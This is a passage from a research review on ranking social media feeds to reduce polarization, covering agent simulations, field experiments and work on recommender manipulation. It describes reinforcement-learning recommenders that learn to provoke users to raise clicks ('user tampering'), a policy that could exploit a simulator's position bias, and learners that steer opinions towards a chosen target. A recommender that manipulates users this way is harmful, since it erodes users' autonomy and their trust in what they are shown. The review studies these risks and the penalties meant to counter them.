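The main criticism of the method concerns validation. Tomašević and colleagues object that most such studies judge agents by whether they seem believable and report only a single run. Larooij and Törnberg improved on the single run by running their simulation five times and checking the results with two other language models. But their evidence of realism is that the simulated platform reproduced familiar patterns, and a simulation can do that for the wrong reasons. Agents might follow their own party because the language model is acting out a stereotype of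 partisans, in which case they could be much harder to influence than real people. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that their agents are black boxes with possible built-in biases, and call the findings a starting point for further research.

### Testing the response to a change

A stronger test is whether agents respond to a changed feed as people did. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* with 13,835 agents, each shown 40 posts at a time. They replaced two or four of the posts with verified news and compared the effect with that of a 2024 experiment in which Yu and colleagues steered real users' YouTube recommendations towards news.

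| | Rise in news share of feed | Rise in news share of activity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real YouTube users | 11.99 points | 16.29 points | 1.36 |
| Agents, two news posts | 4.93 points | 6.55 points | 1.33 |
| Agents, four news posts | 9.86 points | 10.98 points | 1.11 |

The ratios are close, but some of the agreement could be luck, because activity meant watching videos in the real experiment and liking, commenting, reposting or following in the simulation.

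The same simulation also contained an error that a learner would probably exploit. Moving two news posts to the top of the feed produced over four times as much engagement with news as showing four at random positions. In the unmodified feed, 70% of the agents' engagement went to the first three of the 40 posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll, whereas each agent received all 40 posts as one long text, and language models are known to treat different parts of such texts unevenly. A policy free to order posts could earn a high simulated reward just by putting cross-viewpoint posts first. Li and colleagues had no human experiment to check the size of this effect, so their successful test of added news provides little evidence about it.

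Language models' training data may also include accounts of published experiments. Li and colleagues therefore propose using the simulation to predict an experiment's results before running it on people. For a cross-viewpoint policy, developers could commit to predictions of the number and toxicity of replies between opponents before the test begins.

### Checks before and during a live test

Before changing anyone's feed, developers can compare the agents with real behaviour not used in calibration. Tomašević and colleagues set their agents' activity levels from ten months of Voat data and tested the agents against other months. Developers should compare replies between opponents separately, including how often people stay silent and how abusive the worst replies are. They should also check pairs of groups that rarely met under the old ranker, although the logs may contain too few such meetings,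 which is one reason a live test is still necessary.

Developers can also train a policy in one simulator and test it in others with different language models, instructions and rules for opinion change. A policy that lowers toxicity among polite agents but raises it among exaggerated ones isn't ready for real users. Agreement between simulators is more convincing if their known errors differ, as with GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek, which have opposite biases. If the agents in every simulator are too polite, a harmful policy could look safe in all of them.

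A live test can begin without affecting anyone, by recording what the policy would have shown and having people review the most unusual choices. The next stage could be a small group of volunteers, with the policy fixed so that it can't learn from them and the test set to stop automatically if toxicity passes a limit. If 5% of replies are toxic now, about 430 replies in each of two groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. Detecting a rise to 6% would take about 8,200 in each group, and more if a few people write many of the replies. A small volunteer test could therefore detect a large rise in toxicity but couldn't rule out a small one.

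Later stages need more people and more time. They should track whom users follow as well as what they think, because in Zhao and colleagues' model users' network can separate before their opinions do. If real replies are more toxic than the simulation predicted, developers should correct the agents and retrain the policy before adding users, since the policy may have succeeded in simulation because of that error.

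## What changing real feeds did to polarization, toxicity and engagement

None of the field experiments below used reinforcement learning to train a ranker. Some reordered, removed or added posts by fixed rules, and others compared a platform's existing algorithm with a simpler feed. The results show how real people respond to particular feed changes, but not whether a reinforcement-learning ranker would learn to make the same changes or what side effects its training would have.

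Several of the experiments measured affective polarization and time spent on the platform. None reported how abusive people were when they replied to opponents.

### Five rankers on three platforms

Jonathan Stray led the broadest test of redesigned feeds, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, with Budak and 42 other researchers. It ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that sent the top posts of each feed, usually about 50, to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the participants saw them. The researchers randomly assigned two sevenths of participants to the platforms' own ranking and one seventh to each of five new rankers.

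*Uprank Bridging* sorted posts and comments by the average of six experimental bridging scores from Perspective: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* took the same average and subtracted half the average score for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering and moral outrage, and half the average score for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. Suppose one post averages 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for divisive rhetoric and 0.2 for toxicity, and another averages 0.5, 0.1 and 0. *Uprank Bridging* ranks the first post higher. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* ranks the second higher, because it gives the first post 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.25 and the second 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45.

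Both rankers moved posts by about 30% of the list's length on average, or 15 places in a list of 50. The researchers planned to include a nuance score but dropped it because it mostly measured comment length. A policy rewarded for that score would probably have learned to promote long comments.

*Diverse Approval* was the closest to bridging ranking. It replaced posts about political or social issues with others that GPT-4o-mini expected both an average Republican and an average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging. A post needed a predicted score of at least 3 out of 5 for each party. The ranker used a model's predictions instead of real people's approval, and the researchers did not systematically validate those predictions.

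*Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradict partisan stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration. *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings, matched to the topics each user already saw. These posts made up at most 15% of a user's daily feed. Only the two Perspective-based rankers also reordered comments.

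### A small fall in affective polarization

The main index combined the thermometer gap with a question about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. Averaged over the five rankers, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.051. The table gives each ranker's results, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The last column covers combined desktop use of the three platforms, which averaged about 8.5 minutes a day.

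| Ranker | Change in polarization index (standard deviations) | Change in minutes per day |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.26 (−0.55 to 0.04) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.06 (−0.34 to 0.23) |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.30 (−0.59 to −0.02) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | 0.06 (−0.17 to 0.30) |
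| Add News | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.03 (−0.36 to 0.30) |

The thermometer gap alone narrowed by 1.5 points from an average of about 40. Budak and colleagues note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so this would reverse about two and a half years of growth. But the interval runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 0.1, so the change could have reversed as much as five years of growth or none.

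About half of the improvement appears to have come from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Feelings towards the other party warmed by 0.025 standard deviations and feelings towards their own cooled by 0.028, although neither change is statistically significant on its own.

Two of the rankers reduced the index significantly, but this doesn't establish that they work better than the other three. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement of the results, states that the experiment was too small to distinguish the rankers' effects. The most interesting comparison is between the two Perspective-based rankers, which differ only in whether they push hostile posts down. The one that does had almost three times the effect of the other. To detect a difference of that size 80% of the time, an experiment would need roughly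 6,000 users in each group, more than four times as many as the Challenge had.

Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect, although a bridging rule had done well in Törnberg and colleagues' simulation. But the interval for Diverse Approval includes a reduction as large as the best ranker's estimate, and Diverse Approval used predicted approval, so the result is only weak evidence against bridging ranking.

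Budak and colleagues cite a review in which one-off interventions, such as a conversation or a quiz, narrowed the gap by 5.4 points on average. Those effects tend to fade, whereas a platform can keep a ranker running. Budak and colleagues expect that six months was long enough for users to adjust to the new feeds.

Users' general trust in people also rose slightly. Support for political violence, empathy for the other side, well-being and knowledge of the news did not change significantly. Users reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this came from Add News (0.068), which also had the largest estimated fall in polarization, and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064).

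Budak and colleagues have left the toxicity of what participants saw and wrote to a companion study. Some earlier evidence suggests that users' own posts could become less toxic. This happened on both Facebook and Twitter when other researchers used a browser extension to hide toxic posts, though people also consumed 23% less content on Facebook.

### Did engagement fall?

In the Challenge's headline results, use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (0.11 to 0.62) and 0.20 on Reddit (0.05 to 0.34), but rose by 0.32 on X (0.17 to 0.47). These changes are about −7%, −11% and +11% of average use, respectively.

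Budak and colleagues present these results as averages over all five rankers, but they almost exactly match the results for the two Perspective-based rankers alone. This is likely because the comparison matches users by the date their treatment began, and the researchers gave most control users the start date of the Perspective-based rankers. The other three rankers began about a month later, so their users had almost no matching controls. A simple average of the five separate results gives a rise on X of only 0.13 minutes. The polarization results come from a different calculation and don't have this problem.

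On X, use rose by 0.48 minutes a day with the "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" ranker and fell by 0.51 minutes with "Diverse Approval". Across the three platforms combined, only "Diverse Approval" clearly reduced use. For "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", the interval for the change in use runs from a loss of about 4% to a gain of about 3%, so a platform could adopt this ranker without expecting a large loss of desktop time.

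The rise in time spent on X suggests that X's own ranker was not maximizing the time these users spent there. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team concludes that not every platform is on the Pareto front between its business and the good of society. This is plausible, but the extension did not record advertising revenue or time on phones, and X may value either more than desktop time.

### Dropouts and phones

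Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the researchers analysed the 9,386 who completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. Everyone started with at least two weeks of an unaltered feed, so people who left in the first week can't have been reacting to a new ranker. Only 53% of the sample answered at least one of the two later surveys, and the last survey drew 3,739 responses. But the share who answered differed by only 0.3 percentage points between treated and control users, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the results. People willing to keep a research extension for months may still differ from other users.

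The researchers recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. The extension did not change feeds on phones, so many participants saw altered feeds for only part of the day, which probably weakened the effect. The results also seem to depend partly on X. Among participants who had not used X on their computer in the two weeks before treatment, the fall in the index was 0.015, with an interval that includes zero.

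A platform-wide change might have a larger effect, because less polarized users would share less divisive material and writers would adapt to what ranked well. Budak and colleagues expect both effects to help, but writers might learn to earn high compassion or reasoning scores without becoming fairer to opponents. Members of the team are building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for Bluesky and related apps, which could let researchers study these wider effects.

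### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested hostility more directly in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, involved 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer in the summer of 2024. At least 5% of the posts in each participant's feed had to be about politics or social issues.

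A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and distrust of other people. It flagged posts that expressed at least four of the eight. The flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

After three days with an unaltered feed, the researchers intervened for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, they pushed flagged posts far down the treated users' feeds, which cut exposure by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, with 529 people, they added flagged posts that agreed with the user's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. A day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100:

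| Change to the feed | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

People's feelings improved when hostile posts were pushed down and worsened when a few were added, which makes it more likely that the hostile posts caused the change. If pushing them down had helped only by making the feed less political, adding a few would not necessarily have worsened people's feelings. Participants are also unlikely to have responded based on what they guessed the researchers wanted, since 74% noticed no effect on their experience.

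Participants also reported changes in emotion in short surveys inside the feed. Anger fell by 5.1 points out of 100 and sadness by 3.7 when participants saw fewer hostile posts, and they rose by 5.1 and 4.4 when participants saw more. These changes were probably brief, because the researchers found no significant effects on emotion in the survey after the experiment. The researchers did not test whether the warmer feelings lasted beyond the following day.

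Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts, but the experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful drop in engagement. Users who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of the posts they viewed and liked 4.15%, compared with 0.74% and 4.96% in the control group. In the other experiment, users who saw more hostile posts had higher rates of both. All four differences are what one would expect if hostility increases engagement.

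Budak and colleagues describe their 1.5-point result from the Challenge as similar to the 2.1-point result from Piccardi and colleagues, but the two measures differ. Piccardi and colleagues report only warmth towards the other party. The Challenge's figure is the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, which also narrows when they cool towards their own.

### Why the 2020 experiments found no effect

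During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on several large experiments. In one, Nyhan and colleagues reduced the posts people saw from politically like-minded sources on Facebook by about a third. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that this did not produce the expected fall in polarized or extreme attitudes. In another, Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. People used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their attitudes did not detectably change.

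The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team thinks the results most likely differ because Meta's experiments tested different algorithms. Meta tested reducing posts from like-minded sources and showing posts in chronological order. Neither change specifically targets posts that express contempt for opponents. A post from an unfamiliar source can be a thoughtful argument or an insult, and these may have opposite effects that cancel out in the average.

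The size of the change could also matter. Nyhan and colleagues' intervention also reduced uncivil language somewhat, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved flagged posts so far down the feed that users saw very few of them. An effect as small as the Challenge's 0.027 standard deviations is easy to miss, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that a feed has no influence.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) raises two other objections to the Meta experiments. Participants had to agree to take part, so they may have been unusual. A chronological feed also depends on the accounts people follow, which partly reflect their existing tastes. The Challenge and the study by Piccardi and colleagues also relied on volunteers, so recruitment alone can't explain why their results differ from Meta's.

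### Turning X's own algorithm on and off

An experiment on X suggests another reason for the null results. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 active US users to keep to either X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Because they knew which feed each person had used before, they could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

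Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.25). It also moved their views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21). For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on opinions, and it lowered engagement by an estimated 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval that just includes zero.

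The researchers attribute this asymmetry partly to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists, fewer from news organisations and a larger share of conservative posts. Some users began to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see in a chronological feed. Meta's participants may likewise have kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed, in which case turning the ranking off in 2020 would not have undone its earlier influence.

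This explanation is uncertain because only 24% of participants had used the chronological feed beforehand, and they had chosen it themselves. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but people who chose that feed may also have reacted differently for reasons the researchers couldn't measure.

Neither switch changed affective polarization, so a designer who tracked only the thermometer gap would have missed the rightward shift in opinions. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in Democrats' ranked feeds and 5.4% in their chronological ones. Democrats' opinions hardly changed, so this modest increase in exposure to opposing content seems not to have persuaded or provoked them.

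### Random posts on an Indian platform

Kalra studied a much larger change to the feed. TipTop, a pseudonym for an Indian platform similar to TikTok, replaced personalised recommendations with randomly chosen posts for 2 million users and left the feeds of 6 million others unchanged as a control. Kalra analysed the first month, in early 2023, for 231,814 active users who read Hindi. Kalra counted a post as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.2, and was particularly interested in posts attacking India's Muslim minority.

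Treated users saw 27% fewer toxic posts, or about 14 a month instead of 19. They also spent 35% less time on the platform, a much larger drop than in the Challenge. They shared 20% fewer toxic posts, a smaller drop than in the number they saw, because they became more likely to share each one they saw. In a later survey of over 8,000 people, the treated and control groups held similar political attitudes. The survey was precise enough to rule out differences as small as 5 percentage points.

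These averages combine opposite effects on different users. Among the fifth of users who had seen the most toxic content, exposure fell by 49% and toxic shares by 34%. They also viewed 23% fewer posts of any kind, and survey answers suggest that they spent more time on other apps. The fifth who had seen the least toxic content saw about 13 toxic posts a month instead of 10, because a random feed moves everyone towards the average, but they did not share more toxic posts. A platform that had promised not to raise toxicity would have broken that promise for these users, even though its overall figures improved.

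Kalra then used a model to estimate what would happen if only part of the feed were random. In the model, a user's own taste mostly determines what they share:

toxic share of posts shared = (toxic share of feed)^θ × (user's taste for toxic posts)^(1−θ)

θ is estimated at 0.16, so cutting the toxic share of a feed by 1% cuts the toxic share of what the user passes on by only 0.16%. Users also view fewer posts when the feed doesn't match their taste, and this loss grows with the square of the mismatch, measured in logarithms.

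For users with a strong taste for toxic posts, the simulated fall in toxic sharing at 60% random content comes mainly from a change in what they share. At 80% or more the fall is large, but it comes mainly from these users leaving or using the platform less. The formulas show why. Take a user whose personalised feed is 8% toxic, on a platform where 2% of randomly chosen posts are toxic:

| Random share of feed | Toxic share of feed | Fall in toxic share of posts shared | Loss of viewing, compared with a fully random feed |
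|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.4% | 9% | 19% |
| 80% | 3.2% | 14% | 44% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 20% | 100% |

At 60%, the platform gets almost half of the possible change in what the user shares, with about a fifth of the loss in viewing. Kalra concludes that a regulator or platform could choose a mix that balances these effects. However, nobody has tested these mixes on users, and the model assumes that people's tastes never change. It also counts a heavy user leaving the platform as a reduction in toxic sharing, although that person may keep sharing similar posts elsewhere.

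### Do opposing views backfire?

The worry that exposure to opposing views can worsen polarization comes largely from a 2018 experiment by Bail and colleagues, *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization*. They paid Democrats and Republicans to spend a month following a Twitter account that reposted messages from prominent people and organisations on the other side. Republicans became more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change could be due to chance.

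Later experiments did not show that exposure to opposing views generally backfires. In 2021 Levy reported that Facebook users invited to subscribe to news outlets from the other side became slightly less hostile to the opposing party, and the gap between their thermometer ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1 point. Nyhan and colleagues found no detectable effect in either direction. The Challenge's two rankers that added political posts from across the spectrum, Challenging Stereotypes and Add News, showed no sign of backfire.

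The 2018 and 2021 results don't necessarily conflict. Bail and colleagues measured people's positions on political issues, while Levy found a reduction in dislike of the other party. Someone can become more convinced of a policy and still think better of those who oppose it. The sources also differed, and a news report from an opposing outlet may be less provocative than a message from a rival politician.

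Direct conversation may also work differently from a feed. *Opinion dynamics* describes a 2024 experiment by Hobolt and colleagues in which people in Britain discussed immigration on Zoom. Affective polarization fell after discussions in politically mixed groups and rose after discussions in like-minded ones. People on a call can ask questions and see each other's reactions, which they can't do when reading a reposted message.

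Piccardi and colleagues suggest that what a post expresses matters more than which side it comes from. On this view, experiments that add opposing posts get mixed results because those posts include both reasonable arguments and contempt. Showing people less contempt should help even if they see no more of the other side. Their own results support this, as do the results from the Challenge's ranker that pushed toxic posts down.

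Other results fit less well. Add News reduced polarization about as much as that ranker did, without downranking hostile posts. Kalra's intervention cut toxic exposure by about a quarter and left political attitudes unchanged, although it also changed everything else in the feed. A clearer test would give some users more opposing posts, some fewer hostile posts, some both changes, and some neither.

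Reducing hostility may also harm users' mental health. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, used an extension to hide posts and comments with a toxicity score above 0.33 on Facebook, X and Reddit. Over six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression among the 664 participants rose by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control groups, and loneliness rose by 0.34. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect. The researchers suggest that even hostile posts can make people feel connected to their friends and their political side.

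This experiment was fairly small, and its result seems to conflict with the lower anger and sadness that Piccardi and colleagues recorded. The method or the measure may explain the difference, since they moved posts down instead of deleting them and asked about feelings at that moment. The Challenge also moved toxic posts down and found no change in well-being. Demotion therefore looks safer for a platform than removal.

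Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also found that, among the toxic political posts they hid whose affiliation they could identify, most came from the user's own side. Piccardi and colleagues added hostile posts that also agreed with the user's politics, and these posts made people colder towards the other party. PolicySim's reward would not discourage such posts, because an exchange between two people with the same stance earns zero whether it is friendly or full of contempt for the other side. To reproduce the field results with a learned policy, a designer would need to add a penalty for hostile posts, including those the reader agrees with.

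## How a policy that changes opinions can manipulate users

The redesigned rankers in those field experiments followed fixed rules, so they could change people's opinions but couldn't learn which changes led to more clicks. A policy rewarded for clicks over time can learn this. If some kinds of user click more than others, the policy can increase its reward by finding better posts for its current users or by turning them into users who click more. Clicks count the same in both cases, so the policy can learn to change users without anyone intending it.

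Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Each right-wing post also provokes the user, which multiplies the chance of a click on later left-wing posts by 1.1, up to a limit of 75%. Thirty left-wing posts get 12 clicks on average, but seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones get about 18. Over only five posts, replacing the first left-wing post with a right-wing one lowers the average from 2 clicks to 1.86. Moderate users are better targets because they have more room to change. If a user clicks on only 30% of left-wing posts at first, thirty of them get 9 clicks, while ten right-wing posts followed by 20 left-wing ones get 16.

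### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a similar case. They define user tampering as a recommender changing a user's preferences because this raises its later reward. To find out when a system could learn to do this, they diagrammed what each recommendation affects. One path leads from the recommendation to a click and then to a reward, as the designers want. Another leads from the recommendation to a change in the user's preferences, which affects later clicks and therefore later rewards. If the second path exists and some preferences yield more clicks than others, a learner that accounts for later rewards can increase its total reward by changing the user's preferences.

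In one simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. The five users range from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. When a left-wing or right-wing user sees a post from the opposing source, their chance of clicking on their own side's posts rises on average, up to 75%. The recommender receives no information about anyone's politics, only the number of posts it has shown from each source and the clicks they got.

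The recommender uses Q-learning, the method behind the deep Q-networks described earlier, but without a neural network. Its discount factor is 0.999, so later clicks count almost as much as immediate ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose this version because it provably converges to the best policy. With a neural network, they might have seen no tampering only because training had failed to find the tampering policy.

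For roughly the first quarter of the session, the trained policy showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing posts, although they rarely clicked on these. In the second half it mostly showed them left-wing posts, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it treated four new users who were not part of its training in the same way. It did not use this strategy on the centrist, because centrists in the simulator do not react to provocation.

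Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulated users, so their results show that a learner will find and use such an effect, but not that real people have it. They based the effect partly on a 2018 experiment by Bail and colleagues, but later experiments did not find that opposing views generally backfire. Even if people move towards what they see, a policy has an incentive to polarize them as long as partisans react more, and it could do so by showing them increasingly partisan posts from their own side. In an experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, people at the extremes were more willing to like or share news than those near the centre.

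A simple baseline that recommended ten posts at random and then stuck with the user's best source earned about as much reward as the trained policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the learner settled on tampering even though other policies earned similar rewards. The result also means that tampering brought little extra reward in this setting. The baseline can also do harm, since about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing source and provoke the user by chance.

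One possible remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. The recommender then gets no extra reward for changing those preferences. But someone who became interested in politics on their own would still get few political posts. To avoid this, the designer needs to know how the user's preferences would have changed without the recommender.

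### Penalising the shifts a recommender causes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate from logs how a policy changes users' preferences. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from the items they have seen and chosen. Training checks whether those preferences would explain the user's next choice. To forecast the effect of a new policy, the method simulates a choice, adds it to the user's history, estimates the preferences again and repeats. The method needs an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices, but it still worked fairly well when that rule was somewhat wrong.

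The researchers then define "safe shifts", changes that they trust not to be particularly harmful. They use two references. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is the preferences the user would develop with a random recommender, which they call natural. The penalised reward values each chosen item three times:

reward = value under current preferences + value under initial preferences + value under natural preferences

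In their simulation, preferences are directions on a circle. Suppose an item's value is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's preference, and the policy has moved a user from 130° to 270°. An item at 270° is worth 1 under the user's current preference but −0.77 under the starting one. If the user's natural preference is also still 130°, the sum of the item's values under all three preferences is 1 − 0.77 − 0.77 = −0.54. If the policy instead leaves the user at 130° and shows an item there, the total is 3.

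The researchers made users choose more predictably near two points on the circle, so a policy could earn more by moving them. They trained each policy either for immediate reward or for reward over time, with and without the penalty, and scored it on 1,000 runs:

| Policy | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
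| Long-term reward | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate reward, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term reward, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term policy had the highest engagement and moved users furthest. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both references. Engagement was 30% lower than under the unpenalised long-term policy and 8% lower than under the unpenalised short-sighted one, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. The higher sum is weak evidence of success, because the penalised policies were designed to maximise it.

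The short-sighted policy also influenced users, although its training didn't reward this. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore removes the incentive for manipulation but doesn't prevent harmful changes. PolicySim's simulated population also drifted towards one side under a bandit that ignores future rewards.

A platform would have to rely on the learned model of its users, and that model was least accurate for the policy that most needed checking. Among policies trained on the model, the unpenalised long-term policy had an estimated sum of 7.17 but a true sum of 3.36. The penalised policy's estimated sum of 15.15 was close to its true sum of 15.52. The model ranked the two correctly, but a platform that approved every policy with an estimated sum above 7 would have approved the unpenalised policy, which was manipulative.

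### Choosing the safe set

Neither reference is neutral. Using initial preferences penalises a recommender when people learn something or change their minds for good reasons. A random feed reflects whatever people post, so if 70% of political posts lean left, the feed leans left too, and a group can shift the reference by flooding the platform with posts. In the simulation, users with a random recommender drifted in the opposite direction from users with the other policies, so staying near the natural path was a different goal from staying near the starting point.

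Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete and that their method will penalise some harmless policies. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) finds that this problem is general. It compares eight definitions of what an AI system should do when it can influence people's preferences, and each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious.

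Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise one cautious rule from that work, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and often few other policies do. They would instead let a system influence people within several limits. One is that the person, looking back with their final preferences, doesn't regret what happened. This limit alone wouldn't stop a skilled manipulator, who can change people's preferences so that they approve of the result. Requiring their approval both before and after would be stricter. Kanwal and Tran also want explicit bounds on manipulation, but their paper is a mathematical sketch and doesn't test a recommender.

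Recent evidence from real platforms makes the problem less hypothetical. Wang and colleagues report that Pinterest has deployed rewards for long-term engagement on several parts of its site. These rewards have no political aim, but rewarding behaviour that predicts future visits can favour changes in users that make them visit more. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, users who switched to X's ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, but they did not change their party allegiance. The experiment is evidence of influence but not of tampering, because it does not show that X's ranker moved these opinions because doing so raised engagement.

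### The same method with a different target

A policy that can move opinions towards neutral can also move them elsewhere. In *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained a reinforcement learner to steer eight simulated users towards a chosen set of opinions by controlling outside accounts instead of the ranker. The users ended up close to the target. They have no fixed inner opinions, so they are probably easier to steer than real people. A search method without learning did somewhat worse but needed far less computation, so restricting reinforcement learning would not by itself prevent such steering.

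The main term in the learner's cost function is the squared distance between the users' opinions and the target. If the target is neutral, this distance is essentially the polarization index that PACIFIER lowers. Someone with access to such a depolarizing system could therefore turn it into a propaganda system just by changing the target.

*Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) studies manipulation and countermeasures among language-model agents that write posts to each other. The study has no learned policy or recommender. A small number of manipulators noticeably raised polarization. Countermeasures such as neutral content, more varied connections and filters on extreme posts reduced the effect but generally did not return polarization to its original level.

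One countermeasure used accounts that always opposed the dominant view among their contacts. These accounts helped against manipulators, but without manipulators they could increase polarization by exposing moderate users to extreme views. A platform that added opposing voices because it suspected a manipulation campaign could therefore increase polarization if there was no campaign.

### Is moving people to the centre legitimate?

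A depolarizing policy is meant to change users' opinions, so penalizing every shift it causes would treat its success as harm. Its designers have to decide which changes are acceptable, and this is partly a political decision.

The midpoint of a stance scale is a poor default because it depends on how someone wrote the scale. If the scale for a tax runs from abolishing it to keeping it as it is, the midpoint is halving it, but if the scale runs from abolishing the tax to doubling it, the midpoint is keeping it as it is. A policy that moved everyone to the midpoint would promote a tax cut in the first case and the status quo in the second. On a factual question, the midpoint may be wrong.

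Deliberate influence isn't always illegitimate. Kanwal and Tran point out that moral education and public health campaigns are also meant to shape what people want, and that societies often consider this necessary. But people can usually see that a school or a health campaign is trying to influence them, and can argue about its aims. A personalised feed can be optimised for a target its users don't know about, and can show each of them different posts to reach it.

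Stray's goal is more constructive conflict, which he calls conflict transformation, so he doesn't need to choose a correct opinion. He considers changes to what content a platform allows, how it ranks posts and how it presents them. He suggests that combining diverse content with measures of civility may work better than diversity alone, which can worsen polarization in some conditions. *Bridging Systems*, an essay about systems that reward understanding across divides, also rejects uniform opinion as a goal and proposes leaving the substance of civic debate alone.

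Simply suppressing political conflict also has a practical drawback, because removing politics from a platform's feeds might reduce political knowledge and participation along with polarization. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* cites reviews in which social media use is correlated with all three, although these correlations don't prove causation.

Conflict transformation seems the most defensible of these aims for a learned policy, because its reward can leave out users' positions and focus on how they treat each other. Someone still has to make a value judgement about what counts as civil, and people with a serious grievance may have good reason to be angry. This aim also doesn't guarantee a neutral outcome, as the shift in mean stance under PolicySim showed.

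### Who should choose the target

One reason to let users choose is that people who ask for more opposing views have agreed to see them and can stop when they like. Another is that users can disagree about what a good feed is without having one answer imposed on all of them. But a user who enjoys contempt for the other side has little reason to choose a calmer feed, and that contempt also harms other people. Past recommendations may also have shaped what the user now wants.

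A platform has the data to run such a policy, but it also profits from engagement. A regulator can answer to the public, although the government that appoints it may have a stake in the disputes the policy affects. One reasonable arrangement would be for a public body to limit measurable harms without setting a target for opinion, and for users to choose among feeds that stay within those limits.

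Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest another division, within the recommender. Separate models would represent users, content creators and society, and all except the users' model could plan ahead. The part that maximises a user's engagement would then have no incentive to change the user. But rewarding the model for society for low polarization would again create an incentive to change users' opinions.

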